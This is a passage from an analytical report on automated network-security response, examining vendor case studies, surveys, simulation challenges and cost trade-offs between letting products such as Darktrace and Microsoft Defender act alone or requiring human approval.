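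A company can cover those hours with people instead. Sophos compares customers who pay it to monitor their networks with organisations that called it in after an attack. The median time before detection was two days for the first group and five for the second. Sophos sells the monitoring, and organisations that call for emergency help are likely to be those whose defences had failed, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit. It still suggests that some of the gain vendors attribute to automatic action would come from having anyone monitor the network.

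### Attacks that a block interrupted

*How RESPOND Neutralizes Zero-Day Ransomware Attacks* (Heinemeyer, 2020) gives the most precise timing of Darktrace's published cases. A computer at an electronics manufacturer began reading and writing hundreds of files on shared folders it had never used before, encrypting some of them. One second after detecting the ransomware, Darktrace's product, which was in autonomous mode, began restricting the computer to its usual "pattern of life" for five minutes. It then quarantined the computer for 24 hours.

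The ransomware had encrypted four files by the time the product acted. That is a very good result, but it contradicts Heinemeyer's own statement that the product stopped the ransomware "before it could do any damage". The one second is the delay between detection and action. He doesn't give the time between the first encrypted file and detection, which determines how many files a company loses.

The circumstances also favoured the product. The computer didn't normally use that server, so restricting the computer to its usual behaviour stopped the attack completely. It might not have done so if the server had been the user's everyday file server.

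Darktrace did not see the original infection or the malware's contact with its controller, so it detected the attack very late. A person could not have approved the action in one second, and even a two-minute delay could have let the malware encrypt many more files. The case for acting without human approval is strong once ransomware has begun encrypting, because the loss grows with every second and the evidence is unusually clear. Few legitimate programs rewrite hundreds of unfamiliar files and add "HELP_DECRYPT" to their names.

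Darktrace doesn't name the manufacturer, but ITPro's *Darktrace AI’s Antigena helps stop ransomware attack at Dordogne GHT* names a customer, a French group of 11 hospitals that installed the product in 2021. The product detected one of the hospitals' devices downloading .dat files from an unfamiliar address and blocked the attack, which ITPro attributes to the Ryuk ransomware. Naming the customer makes the event easier to check, but the article gives no times and doesn't explain how anyone linked the files to Ryuk. Since the block came before any encryption, the claim that it saved medical devices assumes that this link is correct and that nobody at the hospitals would have noticed the attack before it reached those devices.

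Microsoft's cases from 2023 have more detail. One is the Akira ransomware attack in which Defender contained one stolen account after another. The attack began at an industrial engineering company on a Sunday evening in early June. The intruders scanned the network, moved between servers by remote desktop and tried to disable Defender, but a tamper-protection setting stopped them from disabling it. Defender contained the first account before the intruders tried to encrypt files, though Microsoft doesn't specify when, so the half hour before that attempt isn't Microsoft's response time. Microsoft doesn't claim that the attempt failed on machines without the Defender agent.

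There are two accounts of the second case, at a medical research laboratory. At about 4 a.m. on a Friday in August, intruders reset the password of a disused administrator account, and minutes later they began scanning the network. Microsoft says in the announcement of the feature that the intruders were shut out "immediately" after connecting to a database server and that the laboratory's analysts "didn't even have to lift a finger".

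According to Microsoft's technical description, the intruders had time on that server to try to disable its security software and to run several password-stealing tools. Defender then contained the account at four in the morning, which stopped them from spreading. The laboratory's security team still had to remove them by ending their sessions on two servers and disabling the account in Active Directory, and Microsoft says the incident shows how important that work is. The technical version is much more plausible, and automation plays a smaller but still valuable part in it.

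In both cases the intruders worked from a device without the Defender agent. Chapman describes a three-hour attack, documented by CrowdStrike, in which the intruders touched only one computer that had endpoint security software. In another attack, intruders launched ransomware from an unpatched webcam. Sophos found unprotected systems in 29% of its cases. An endpoint product can contain an unprotected device but can't isolate it.

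### The World Leaks attack

In January 2026, intruders encrypted files at a healthcare organisation where Darktrace's autonomous response was active. They had been inside the network for about three months. Kelly (2026), in *When Reality Diverges from the Playbook*, attributes the attack to World Leaks, a criminal group that claimed to have given up encryption and to make money only by threatening to publish stolen data.

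| Date | Activity |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | The intruders probably enter through a Fortinet appliance, guess passwords from it, and use an administrator account to run programs on other machines |
| November | They open hidden channels through Cloudflare's tunnelling service and start uploading data to cloud storage |
| December | A DNS server contacts an outside address associated with malware; more than 80 gigabytes go to the storage service MEGA |
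| January 2026 | They encrypt files and leave a ransom note |

According to Kelly, the product blocked suspicious connections at first, which gave the customer time to deal with the intruders. When those blocks expired, the attack continued. The product kept taking new actions as the attack progressed, but the intruders still managed to steal the data and encrypt files.

The blocks did not remove the intruders' means of access. The intruders had a working administrator password and had probably taken over the appliance. Blocking one connection changes neither, so they can wait or try another route. Somebody has to change the passwords, rebuild the appliance and close the tunnels. Microsoft's documentation for small businesses similarly describes its own feature as a way to limit an attack and give the security team more time to deal with it fully.

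Kelly blames blocks that expire and security teams that "cannot respond quickly enough". She doesn't say when the blocks happened or how long they lasted, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. If the first blocks came in October, the customer had about three months to respond, and a faster product would have made little difference. If they came in January, the team may have had only hours, but the product had already let most of the attack through. Neither possibility fits the claim that speed was the main problem.

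How much time a block buys depends on its length and on whether the product catches the intruder again afterwards. Suppose a product first blocks an intruder at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody reads the alert until 8 a.m. on Monday, 62 hours later. The intruder tries again as soon as each block ends. The product detects each new attempt with a fixed probability, and a single miss lets the attack continue:

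| Length of each block | Blocks needed | Chance of lasting until Monday if the product catches 90% of attempts | Chance if it catches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 372 | Almost 0% | 2% |
| 1 hour | 62 | 0.2% | 54% |
| 24 hours | 3 | 81% | 98% |

The table understates the value of short blocks, since a product that misses one attempt may catch the next stage. But one miss can allow serious damage. At 100 megabits a second, 80 gigabytes takes an hour and 47 minutes to upload, so the transfer to MEGA would have needed only one evening without detection.

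Longer blocks give more protection while the security team is away, but they also make every false positive last longer. A company with nobody on duty at weekends therefore needs longer blocks than one with a night shift, and is less able to notice and reverse mistaken ones. A compromise would be to start with a short block and extend it only while the evidence of an attack remains or grows stronger, as Darktrace did at the electronics manufacturer. That works against noisy ransomware, but less well against an intruder who goes quiet and returns a week later with an administrator's password.

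Darktrace deserves credit for publishing the case. Vendors seldom describe attacks that succeeded while their product was running, so the ratio of successes to failures in their blogs is almost no evidence of the ratio in practice.

### Comparisons with and without automatic action

Measuring how much damage a block prevented requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. Heinemeyer thinks it likely that thousands of files would have been encrypted at the electronics manufacturer. He may be right, but the ransomware could have crashed, or a user could have noticed it and unplugged the computer.

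Darktrace's *How ransomware unfolds with and without Autonomous Response* tries to fill this gap by comparing four attacks on companies that were trialling the product, where it couldn't act freely, with two attacks where it could. Those two hit the electronics manufacturer and a company that REvil ransomware reached in July 2021 through software from the IT supplier Kaseya. At the second company, the product restricted an infected laptop to its normal activity, and the network's files survived.

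The four attacks without autonomous mode ended in different ways:

- At an American agricultural company, the security team read Darktrace's alerts and stopped the attack before encryption.
- At a retailer, the product generated 15 incident reports that nobody read, and the ransomware succeeded.
- At a Canadian energy company, encryption began just over 12 hours after the first scanning, mostly outside working hours, and the intruders took 1.95 terabytes of data.
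- At a Canadian defence contractor, the intruders spread for 48 hours and then encrypted the devices that the product wasn't protecting.

Only the attack on the energy company moved fast enough to make a strong case for a rapid response, and even there, 12 hours would have been plenty for a team on night duty. The retailer's problem was that nobody opened the reports. Autonomous mode would probably have helped, but so would an employee who read them. The agricultural company's case shows that people are not always too slow.

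The defence contractor's case offers the best comparison, because the intruders attacked a network that had both protected and unprotected devices. Darktrace had activated autonomous response on a few devices, and those escaped encryption. But Darktrace doesn't report whether the intruders tried to encrypt them. If the customer chose unimportant laptops for the trial, the intruders might have ignored them.

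Microsoft describes two attacks on networks that ran Defender on some machines and another vendor's product on others. In early 2024, intruders tried to encrypt about 2,100 user devices running Defender and 1,000 servers running the other product at a multinational company. Microsoft says attack disruption started within two minutes of Defender recognising the first wave and saved more than 2,000 of the user devices. In the other case, Microsoft says the domain controllers running Defender survived, while intruders encrypted those running a different product.

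These cases are better evidence than a single success story, since the unprotected machines show that the intruders were capable of encryption. But they don't isolate the effect of acting automatically, because servers and laptops have different weaknesses, and the other product may have been badly configured or set only to raise alerts. Microsoft also chose which cases to publish, and a competitor could presumably find companies with the opposite results.

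Totals across all customers avoid the problem of selective examples, though Microsoft calculates them from its own data. In October 2023 it said that attack disruption had saved 91% of targeted devices from encryption and had spared 6,500 devices since August. In a later post, Microsoft claimed that it had saved more than 270,000 devices and disabled nearly half a million compromised accounts "in recent months", and that it disrupted ransomware in three minutes on average.

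"Saved" devices are hard to count. Suppose an intruder with an administrator's account encrypts 10 computers in a company of 5,000 before Defender contains the account. Microsoft could count the 4,990 others as saved, or only the 50 the intruder had tried to reach. The number of disabled accounts is easier to interpret. At Microsoft's claimed precision of 99%, up to about 5,000 of those half a million accounts could have been disabled by mistake, interrupting people or programs doing legitimate work.

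Microsoft also reports that over 18 months the number of organisations targeted by ransomware rose to 2.75 times its earlier level, while the likelihood of encryption for Defender for Endpoint customers fell by two-thirds. It calls attack disruption a key reason for the fall. If the likelihood is per attack, the two changes nearly cancel out. For example, if 100 targeted customers with a 30% chance of encryption became 275 with a 10% chance, the number encrypted would fall only from 30 to about 27. If the likelihood is per customer, the number of victims fell by two-thirds. Even then, attack disruption may not explain the whole fall, because intruders were also shifting from encryption to data theft and customers were improving their other defences.

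A vendor could settle much of this with an experiment, though none appears to have published one. Many customers start in human confirmation mode and plan to switch to autonomous mode later, so the vendor could choose their switching dates at random and compare those who had switched with those still waiting. If 2% of customers faced a serious ransomware attempt each year, and autonomous mode cut the chance of encryption from 30% to 15%, detecting the difference reliably would take about 240 attacks, or 12,000 customers for a year. Darktrace says it protects 10,000 organisations, so the experiment would be slow but feasible. It could also measure hours lost to wrong blocks.

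### Tests by outsiders

Independent laboratories have partly tested whether automated blocking limits damage. AV-Comparatives, an Austrian testing company, runs targeted attacks against endpoint products in its Endpoint Prevention and Response Test. It records whether each product stopped the attack or only reported it, and includes the cost of blocking legitimate work in its overall comparison. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, added harmless activity to its 2024 evaluation of security products to count false positives as well as detections and blocks.

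Scoring both together stops a product from winning by blocking everything. But the harmless activity in a laboratory is limited to what the testers thought to include, so it lacks things like a forgotten backup job or an accounts department's year-end work. The tests are therefore more informative about detecting a signature or a malicious program than about Darktrace's anomaly detection. They are also too short to show what happens when a block expires before the security team has acted.

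### Defenders trained in simulation

Researchers who train software to defend networks can repeat an attack thousands of times and score both the damage and the disruption. The best-known tests are the CAGE Challenges, public competitions organised by defence researchers from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Many entrants use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions improve its score.

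The second challenge, in 2022, used a simulated network of 13 machines. Some were users' computers, some were company servers, and one was an operational server that the attacker was trying to disrupt. At each step the defender could inspect a machine, remove a malicious program, set up a decoy service, or restore the machine from a clean copy. The score started at zero and could only fall:

| Event | Points lost |
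|---|---|
| Attacker has full control of a user's computer | 0.1 per step |
| Attacker has full control of a server | 1 per step |
| Attacker disrupts the operational server | 10 each time |
| Defender restores any machine | 1 |

The penalty for restoring a machine applies whether or not the attacker was on it, so it corresponds to R in the fuller cost rule, and D is zero. If an attacker would otherwise hold a user's computer for 20 steps, restoring it saves 2 points, and the defender should act only if the chance of an attack is above 50%. If restoring a machine would prevent one disruption of the operational server, it saves 10 points, and a 10% chance is enough. A good defender learns roughly these priorities without being given them explicitly.

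The scoring leaves out much of what makes the decision difficult in a company. The penalty for restoring a user's computer is the same as for restoring a server that everybody depends on, whereas the earlier example put the costs at 2,000 and 400,000. The fourth challenge is more realistic in this respect, because simulated users try to work on the network and the score falls when they can't.

The second challenge also can't measure the value of speed. The attacker and defender each take one action per step, and the attacker always waits for the defender's turn, so a program's score is the same whether it takes a minute or a millisecond to decide.

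Defenders that succeed in one simulated network do less well even in another simulated network. In *Beyond CAGE* (2022), Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, whose entry took second place, tested their defenders on altered networks and against an attack strategy the defenders hadn't trained on. Every defender did worse in both tests. On the altered networks, how much worse depended on the change, and the new attacker's strategy was less efficient than the ones the defenders had learned to beat. A company's network changes every week and its intruders don't follow a script, so a learned defender would probably lose more of its skill there.

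Language models are appealing for this work partly because they don't need training on each network. The agents in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* are penalized for shutting down applications, as part of the same effort to make a defender weigh disruption against protection. But in the simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, automatic containment stopped only about half as many attacks as human review, which is a reason not to judge such agents by speed. A faster system would still have missed the attacks that the model had classified as benign.

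## Why many organisations require a person to approve each action

In the language-model simulation, a person reviewed every alert, but real security teams go home at night. If a product in human confirmation mode proposes a block at 2 a.m., the outcome depends on whether anyone is awake to approve it and what the product does if nobody answers.

### From proposal to approval or expiry

Approving an action usually takes a few clicks. Google Cloud's *Respond to Pending Actions from Your Workdesk* describes a list of pending actions, each with a message for the analyst, who then chooses "Execute" or "Skip". An administrator can add a countdown showing the time left. The actions belong to playbooks, which are prepared sequences of response steps. Skipping one step doesn't stop the rest, so the analyst needs to know what the later steps will do.

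According to Microsoft, an analyst using Defender opens the investigation, selects the pending action and reads its details before approving or rejecting it. Trend Micro lets a customer choose who receives the approval requests for each type of action, but these settings apply to only one of its apps. Its automated playbooks and managed service have their own approval settings, so a customer could easily require approval for isolating a computer in one place and forget to require it in another.

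If nobody answers an approval request, the action doesn't happen. According to Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities*, Defender treats a pending action as rejected if it times out after seven days. Trend Micro's pending actions also expire after seven days, after which nobody can carry them out. In a 2026 blog post, Everywan urged mid-sized companies to check whether they depend on Microsoft's seven-day limit.

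A seven-day limit makes sense for the actions that Microsoft's rule covers, such as quarantining a file or removing a scheduled task, because removing a malicious file on the fifth day still prevents it from running later. The same limit would be useless for cutting a connection, because an upload that starts on Monday night will have finished long before the following Sunday. An expired proposal has the same effect as one that an analyst rejected, so a company that wants to learn from its rejections has to separate the two.

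### How many organisations require approval

The most quoted figures come from a survey of more than 1,500 security executives, IT managers, administrators and practitioners. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) announced the survey in February, and Darktrace added more results in a May post, *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). SecurityInfoWatch's *Arctic Wolf Report Highlights Growing Trust Gap as AI Adoption Accelerates* covers a similar survey of 1,350 security and IT decision-makers by Sapio Research for Arctic Wolf, a security monitoring company.

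| Figure | What it measures | Publisher |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | Security professionals who let AI take remediation actions with no human in the loop | Darktrace |
| 86% | Those who don't allow even small remediation actions without human oversight | Darktrace |
| 74% | Those who limit AI's autonomy in the SOC until explainability improves | Darktrace |
| 89% | Those who say they have good visibility into the AI's reasoning | Darktrace |
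| 85% | Darktrace customers who deploy detection and autonomous response in parallel | Darktrace |
| 53% | Those who trust AI with narrow actions, such as blocking a malicious address at a firewall | SecurityInfoWatch |

The 14% and the 86% add up to 100%, so they probably come from the same question, but the wording differs. A company whose security product blocks a connection at night and whose analyst reviews the block in the morning has human oversight but no human in the loop, so it could fall into either group.

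The question also asks about AI in general, not automated response products. In the same survey, 77% said their security tools included generative AI, while only 35% said they used unsupervised machine learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data and is central to Darktrace's anomaly detection. A respondent thinking of an AI assistant could truthfully answer that it never acts alone, even if the company's firewall drops traffic automatically and Microsoft's attack disruption disables the company's accounts.

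Explainability can't be the only reason for caution. If 89% have good visibility into the reasoning and 74% are waiting for better explanations, at least 63% must be in both groups, assuming everyone answered both questions. Perhaps those in both groups can see which events led to a decision but still can't tell whether it was right.

Arctic Wolf's 53% measures trust in AI to block an address, not what organisations permit, so it doesn't contradict Darktrace's 14%. The survey suggests that many people trust AI less to respond to threats than to detect them. 72% of respondents considered AI more capable than people at identifying threats, so at least 19% hold this view but don't trust AI to block an address. SecurityInfoWatch attributes the low trust to concerns about false positives. Arctic Wolf also reports a figure of 14%, but that is the share of organisations that call AI central to their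 security strategy.

Darktrace doesn't appear to have published figures on how many of its customers use each mode. If its customers resembled the people in its survey, most of the 85% would have the product in human confirmation mode, but Darktrace says many organisations switch to autonomous mode within weeks.

Darktrace's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) claims that in the "vast majority of cases" people learn only afterwards that the product has thwarted a threat. This claim is about the share of threats, so it does not show that most customers used autonomous mode. In human confirmation mode, the product can thwart a threat only after somebody approves an action, so customers in autonomous mode could account for nearly all the thwarted threats even if they were a minority.

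Some organisations may require approval only because it was the default when they signed up. In Defender for Endpoint, Microsoft made fully automated file clean-up the default for customers who joined on or after August 16, 2020. Earlier customers who hadn't defined any device groups got a default that requires approval for every file.

### Blame, ownership and explanations

An analyst who approves a wrong block is easy to blame, because the log records who approved it. Blame for a missed attack is usually more spread out, since the intruder caused the damage and several people and products failed to notice. An analyst who expects more trouble for an outage than for a missed attack will want more evidence before approving a block than the company's costs would justify. In Arctic Wolf's survey, accountability was among the concerns slowing the adoption of AI agents.

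Requiring approval can also expose an organisation to blame. If an attack succeeds after the product proposed a block, the organisation's insurer or regulator can find the unanswered proposal in the log. Vendors have their own interest in human approval, because it moves some of the responsibility for a missed attack to the customer, while autonomous mode makes the vendor look responsible for every wrong block. Darktrace's registration document, for example, lists attacks "not properly acted on" by a customer among the events outside Darktrace's control.

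<br>

A more practical problem is that the security team can take a server offline but often doesn't run it, and may not know who does. In *Why AAA Washington Chose Autonomous Response*, Nichols (2022) gives an example from the motoring and insurance organisation where he worked as a security analyst. In the first week, Darktrace's product revealed that a backup appliance was sending a gigabyte of data to a data centre on the East Coast every other night. His team hadn't known about it.

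Nichols doesn't say whether the transfers were legitimate. Blocking legitimate transfers could have left the organisation without recent backups, and it might not have noticed until it needed one. If the transfers were not legitimate, another gigabyte would have left the network for every two nights of waiting. To decide correctly, an analyst would have needed to find the person who had set up the appliance, which is unlikely when the approval request arrives at two in the morning.

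Even with a clear explanation, a person may not be able to tell whether a block is justified. Darktrace describes an intrusion into a customer's Azure cloud system on October 20, 2026. The intruder used a compromised account to list keys and passwords, took over the identities of several applications, and changed security rules. Administrators and their automated tools do all of these things legitimately. Darktrace's analysts found the actions suspicious only as a sequence, so a person asked to approve a block after the first step would have had little evidence to judge by. The intruder's access was already spreading by the time the sequence was clear, so approval at that point would have come late.

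### Hospitals and industrial plants

A wrong block in an office wastes time and money, but in a hospital or a chemical plant it can injure people. If a product cuts the connection between a controller and the screen that displays its readings, the controller may keep running a pump while the operator can no longer see the pressure. Blocking traffic in the other direction could stop the operator from shutting down the pump. These harms are hard to include in a cost threshold because few organisations would put a price on an injury and let software weigh it against the risk of data theft.

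NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (SP 800-82, 2023) covers equipment that monitors or controls physical processes. The guide puts human safety first and warns that ordinary IT responses, such as restarting a machine, may be unacceptable where a process has to keep running. A response that works well on laptops can therefore be wrong for a controller, even when the detection is correct.

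In December 2025, cyber security agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The document asks operators to keep people involved in important decisions and to make sure that a process can continue safely if the AI fails. It also advises against letting large language models make safety decisions. The guidance covers AI in industrial systems generally, so it doesn't rule out every automatic block. For instance, cutting an office laptop's connection to the plant network could protect the process without touching any equipment that controls it.

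The approver also needs the right knowledge. A SOC analyst can judge whether traffic looks like an attack but probably doesn't know what a valve will do if its controller loses contact, while the engineer on shift knows the valve but may not recognise the attack. Requiring approval from both is safer but slower, so a plant that does this needs to agree beforehand which connections anyone may cut in an emergency.

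Waiting for approval can also hurt people, since ransomware can close an operating theatre just as a wrong block can. This is a reason for hospitals to separate the equipment that treats patients from the computers that handle email, so that they can automate responses on the email computers without risking the treatment equipment.

### What waiting cost in the XorDDoS case

Darktrace (2022) published a detailed timeline of an attack on a customer running Darktrace's product in human confirmation mode. The malware, XorDDoS, takes over mostly Linux machines and uses them to flood other organisations' systems with traffic. The attacked device accepted SSH connections from the internet and had received thousands of failed login attempts over the previous five days.

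| Local time, August 15, 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| Midnight | An address associated with web scanning logs in over SSH, stays about 90 minutes and uploads 3.3 megabytes |
| 06:07 | Darktrace flags the device's download of a ZIP file from an Iraqi mirror site |
| 06:36 | The product proposes blocking all the device's outgoing connections for an hour |
| 06:59 | The device downloads two malicious programs disguised as text files |
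| 07:01 to 07:04 | Darktrace flags the malware's repeated attempts to contact its controllers |
| 07:36 | The proposed block would have ended |
| 08:54 | The customer quarantines the device by hand |

Nobody approved the proposed block in the 23 minutes before the malware arrived, and the customer acted 2 hours and 18 minutes after the proposal. Darktrace concludes that autonomous mode would have "entirely prevented" the attack.

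The block would probably have prevented the downloads at 06:59, because the device had to open an outgoing connection to fetch the programs. But it would have ended at 07:36, 78 minutes before the customer stepped in. The claim holds only if the intruder didn't try again during those 78 minutes or the product caught every new attempt.

The intruder also had another way in, because the block covered outgoing connections and the SSH connection at midnight was incoming. The intruder had already used that connection to upload 3.3 megabytes and, after noticing that the download had failed, could have logged in again and uploaded the malware directly. Darktrace argues that the extra hour would have given staff time to come back online. That may be true, but in the actual case Darktrace's analysts also alerted the customer to the malware, and the quarantine still came well after 07:36.

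An analyst might not have approved the block promptly either. At 06:36 the analyst would have known that the device had downloaded a ZIP file from a site that Darktrace had seen on this network only once before. There was no outside intelligence against the site or the file. Mirror sites distribute copies of software, so the analyst could reasonably have taken the download for an update and rejected the block.

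Waiting seems to have done only modest damage here. The customer's firewall apparently blocked the malware's attempts to reach its controllers, and Darktrace doesn't report that the device attacked anyone. The device stayed on the network until September 7, more than three weeks after the quarantine, and made hundreds of thousands of attempts in total. The same delay could have done far more damage if the malware had been encrypting files.

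Darktrace describes a worse outcome at one of its customers. In June 2024 a former employee logged in to the company's Google Workspace from an unfamiliar address and downloaded a file containing its customers' details and payment information. Darktrace says autonomous response, which wasn't active, would have logged the user out and disabled the account at the unusual login. That would have protected the data, but the same rule would also disable the account of a current employee who logs in from a hotel, so a company might want a person to check first. Closing the former employee's account when they left would have prevented the login without that risk.

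### Whether approval adds judgement

Approval is worth the delay only if the person catches mistakes that the product would have made. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each of which can be automated to a different degree. In human confirmation mode, the product gathers the evidence, interprets it and picks the response, so the person decides only whether to carry it out. Unless approvers check other sources, they can judge the product's conclusion only from the evidence and interpretation it gives them.

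Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a computer's advice. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid that was usually right. People with the aid did worse on the monitoring task than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to report, and they followed its wrong recommendations even though other instruments, which they knew to be reliable, contradicted it.

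The size of the effect may not carry over to a security operations centre, because the volunteers weren't security analysts and the task was a simulated flight. But an approver may lack the reliable second instrument that the volunteers could check. The workload also encourages quick approvals. If a product proposes 1,000 small actions a day and each takes 30 seconds to review, approving them takes more than eight hours. Darktrace makes a similar point about backlogs and the strain on analysts, though it has an interest in selling autonomy.

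AI assistants could make the problem worse. In November 2026, Darktrace announced a connector that lets an AI assistant retrieve its alerts. In one suggested use, the assistant presents alerts one at a time, summarises each and recommends a response for the analyst to confirm. This saves reading time, but the analyst may be approving one AI system's summary of another's conclusion. Darktrace advises customers to keep human oversight of disruptive actions, but this won't help much if the person reads only the summary.

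The earlier cost figures show how much depends on the reviewer. An unchecked attack costs 500,000, and acting at once averts half of that. Suppose that waiting for approval reduces the share averted to a quarter. A wrong isolation costs 2,000 for a laptop and 400,000 for the core server, and the reviewer never rejects a correct proposal. The expected saving, compared with doing nothing, is then:

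| Machine and chance of an attack | Act alone | Ask a reviewer who catches 90% of mistakes | Ask a reviewer who approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, 50% | 124,000 | 62,400 | 61,500 |
| Core server, 50% | −75,000 | 42,500 | −137,500 |
| Core server, 90% | 185,000 | 108,500 | 72,500 |

Asking a reviewer to approve the action isn't worthwhile for the laptop, because even a perfect reviewer could save very little. It is the best choice for the server when the evidence is evenly balanced, because letting the product act alone would do more harm than good and doing nothing would let a likely attack continue. This benefit depends entirely on the reviewer's judgement. If the reviewer approves everything, asking is worse than letting the product act alone, because the company still suffers every wrong block and also loses time on the real attacks.

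The figures assume that isolating the server adds no cost when the attack is real, and that somebody answers the request for approval. At night, with nobody on duty, asking saves nothing in any row.

Even careful reviewers can do harm when the product is very accurate. If it proposes 1,000 blocks at 99% precision, 10 are wrong. A reviewer who rejects nine of those but also rejects 2% of the correct ones will let about 20 real attacks continue. Whether the review helps overall depends on how much harm the nine wrong blocks would have done.

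Microsoft says that customers with full automation had 40% more high-confidence malware samples removed than customers with lower levels of automation, which is some evidence that requiring approval reduces protection. Part of the difference is probably due to proposed actions that nobody approved or rejected. But customers who choose full automation may also differ in other ways, such as having more malware to remove, and the comparison doesn't count legitimate files that the product removed by mistake.

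A company could test its own approvals more directly by mixing a few harmless test cases into the queue and counting how many the analysts reject. The action would be disconnected in these cases so that approving one does no damage. The company could also record how long each decision takes, because a team that approves everything within ten seconds adds little except delay.

### Autonomy by time, device and action

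Darktrace's customers can combine modes, and the simplest compromise is to let the product act without approval outside office hours. In the XorDDoS case, a schedule that allowed this until 8 a.m. would have started the block at 06:36.

Approval is slowest at night, when a wrong block also interrupts fewer people. But many legitimate jobs run at night, including backups, software updates and large transfers like the one at AAA Washington. No user is there to complain if one of these jobs is blocked, so a wrong block may last until somebody discovers that a backup is missing. Automatic blocking at night therefore works better for employees' laptops than for the servers that run these jobs.

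The cost table is a reason to set different rules for devices according to how much depends on them. The product could isolate laptops without approval, ask before isolating a server, and only send alerts about medical and industrial equipment. This requires an accurate list of devices. If a company runs its payroll from an old laptop that is listed as an ordinary one, the product could isolate it without asking.

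A company can also divide actions by severity. For example, it might let the product block a single connection without approval but require approval for a quarantine. According to Darktrace, the AI agents in Microsoft's new security system, Perception, can similarly act within limits that the security team sets, while people approve the actions with the greatest impact.

Microsoft Defender can be set to require approval for removing malicious files depending on where they are. At one level, it removes them automatically unless they are in core folders such as the Windows directory. At a stricter level, it removes files without approval only from temporary folders. This is sensible, because a program seldom needs its temporary files for long, whereas removing the wrong Windows file can disable the computer, as happened with McAfee's faulty update in 2010.

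Attack disruption acts without approval even at the "semi" level, so keeping it away from a group of devices requires the "no automated response" setting. That setting also turns off automated investigations, so a hospital that only wanted a person to approve containment would lose those too. Microsoft's *Review remediation actions following an automated investigation* gives the example of an imaginary company that uses the setting and has no pending or logged actions for those devices.

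Entries on exclusion lists tend to remain after the reason for them has gone. An administrator may exempt a server during a difficult migration and leave the company a year later, with the exemption still in force. Each entry should have an owner and an end date.

Organisations could also change what happens when nobody answers. The scale that Parasuraman and colleagues use has a level between asking for approval and acting alone, where the computer gives a person limited time to object before acting. With a 15-minute limit, the XorDDoS block would have started at 06:51, eight minutes before the malware arrived, and an analyst on duty could still have stopped the block. Fifteen minutes would be far too long once ransomware had started encrypting files, so the limit has to depend on the threat.

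The product could also act first and require approval to continue. It might block a connection for an hour, notify an analyst and extend the block only if the analyst agrees. This limits how long a mistaken block lasts, but an hour is too short for a company whose staff start at nine. The XorDDoS customer would have needed somebody to approve the extension by 07:36.

Some companies could pay an outside team to answer approval requests at night. In Darktrace's survey, 85% of respondents preferred to get new SOC capabilities as a managed service. AAA Washington considered an outside SOC but decided against it, partly because the SOC's technicians wouldn't know the organisation's systems. Approval is only useful if the approver can tell a new backup from data theft, so an outside team would need a current list of important systems and the phone number of somebody who can explain them.

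### Trial periods and the move to autonomous mode

In most vendors' accounts of adoption, the customer installs the product, watches what it proposes, and lets it act once the proposals look right. Darktrace's registration document describes free trials of about three weeks, after which the sensors often stay in place because the product has already learned the customer's network.

Nichols set Antigena to human confirmation mode at AAA Washington because the organisation was "naturally risk-averse". He says the product took about two weeks to learn the network, and that its actions were extremely accurate and caused little disruption. It never quarantined a device. He doesn't say how many actions the product proposed, how many were wrong, or when it began to act alone.

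AAA Washington had bought the product because the organisation couldn't respond to an attack at 3 a.m. It started cautiously, with a trial in human confirmation mode, so throughout the trial it was still exposed to such attacks unless somebody woke up and answered the notification.

Bruckstein (2026), in *Resilience at the Speed of AI*, describes a slower approach in higher education. At an institution that had recently suffered a ransomware attack, he gave Darktrace's product 90 days to learn normal behaviour before switching it to fully autonomous mode. Ninety days would normally include three month-ends, while a two-week trial could include none. But 90 days doesn't cover a full academic year, so the product might encounter its first enrolment week or exam period after the switch to autonomous mode.

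Bruckstein reports that in one 30-day period the product ran more than 2,500 investigations and "autonomously resolved 92% of all false positives", leaving fewer than 200 cases for his staff. Eight per cent of 2,500 is 200, so the 92% seems to be the share of investigations that the product closed without a person. That figure doesn't show how many it closed correctly, and he doesn't report how many legitimate connections it blocked. Darktrace published both his account and Nichols's on its own blog, where unhappy customers are unlikely to appear.

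If all 30 proposals in a company's trial turn out to be correct, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10%, using the usual 95% confidence level. Supporting an error rate of 1% or less takes about 300 correct proposals in a row. A small company may not see that many in a year, so it can't demonstrate that level of accuracy in a three-week trial, even if every proposal is correct.

The calculation also assumes that the proposals resemble those the product will make later. Three hundred correct proposals to block laptops' connections to suspicious websites are weak evidence of how accurate its proposals about a database server will be. A company could therefore automate one type of action at a time, starting where proposals are frequent and mistakes do little harm. It could keep requiring approval for rare actions where mistakes could do serious harm and it has little evidence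 of the product's accuracy.

Trials in human confirmation mode also don't show the company what an unapproved block would have broken, because the block never happens. To find out, the company has to ask the device's user what they were doing at the time, or let the product act without approval on the devices of a few volunteers who know whom to call if something breaks. It also has to review the proposals that expired overnight, because autonomous mode would change those outcomes most.
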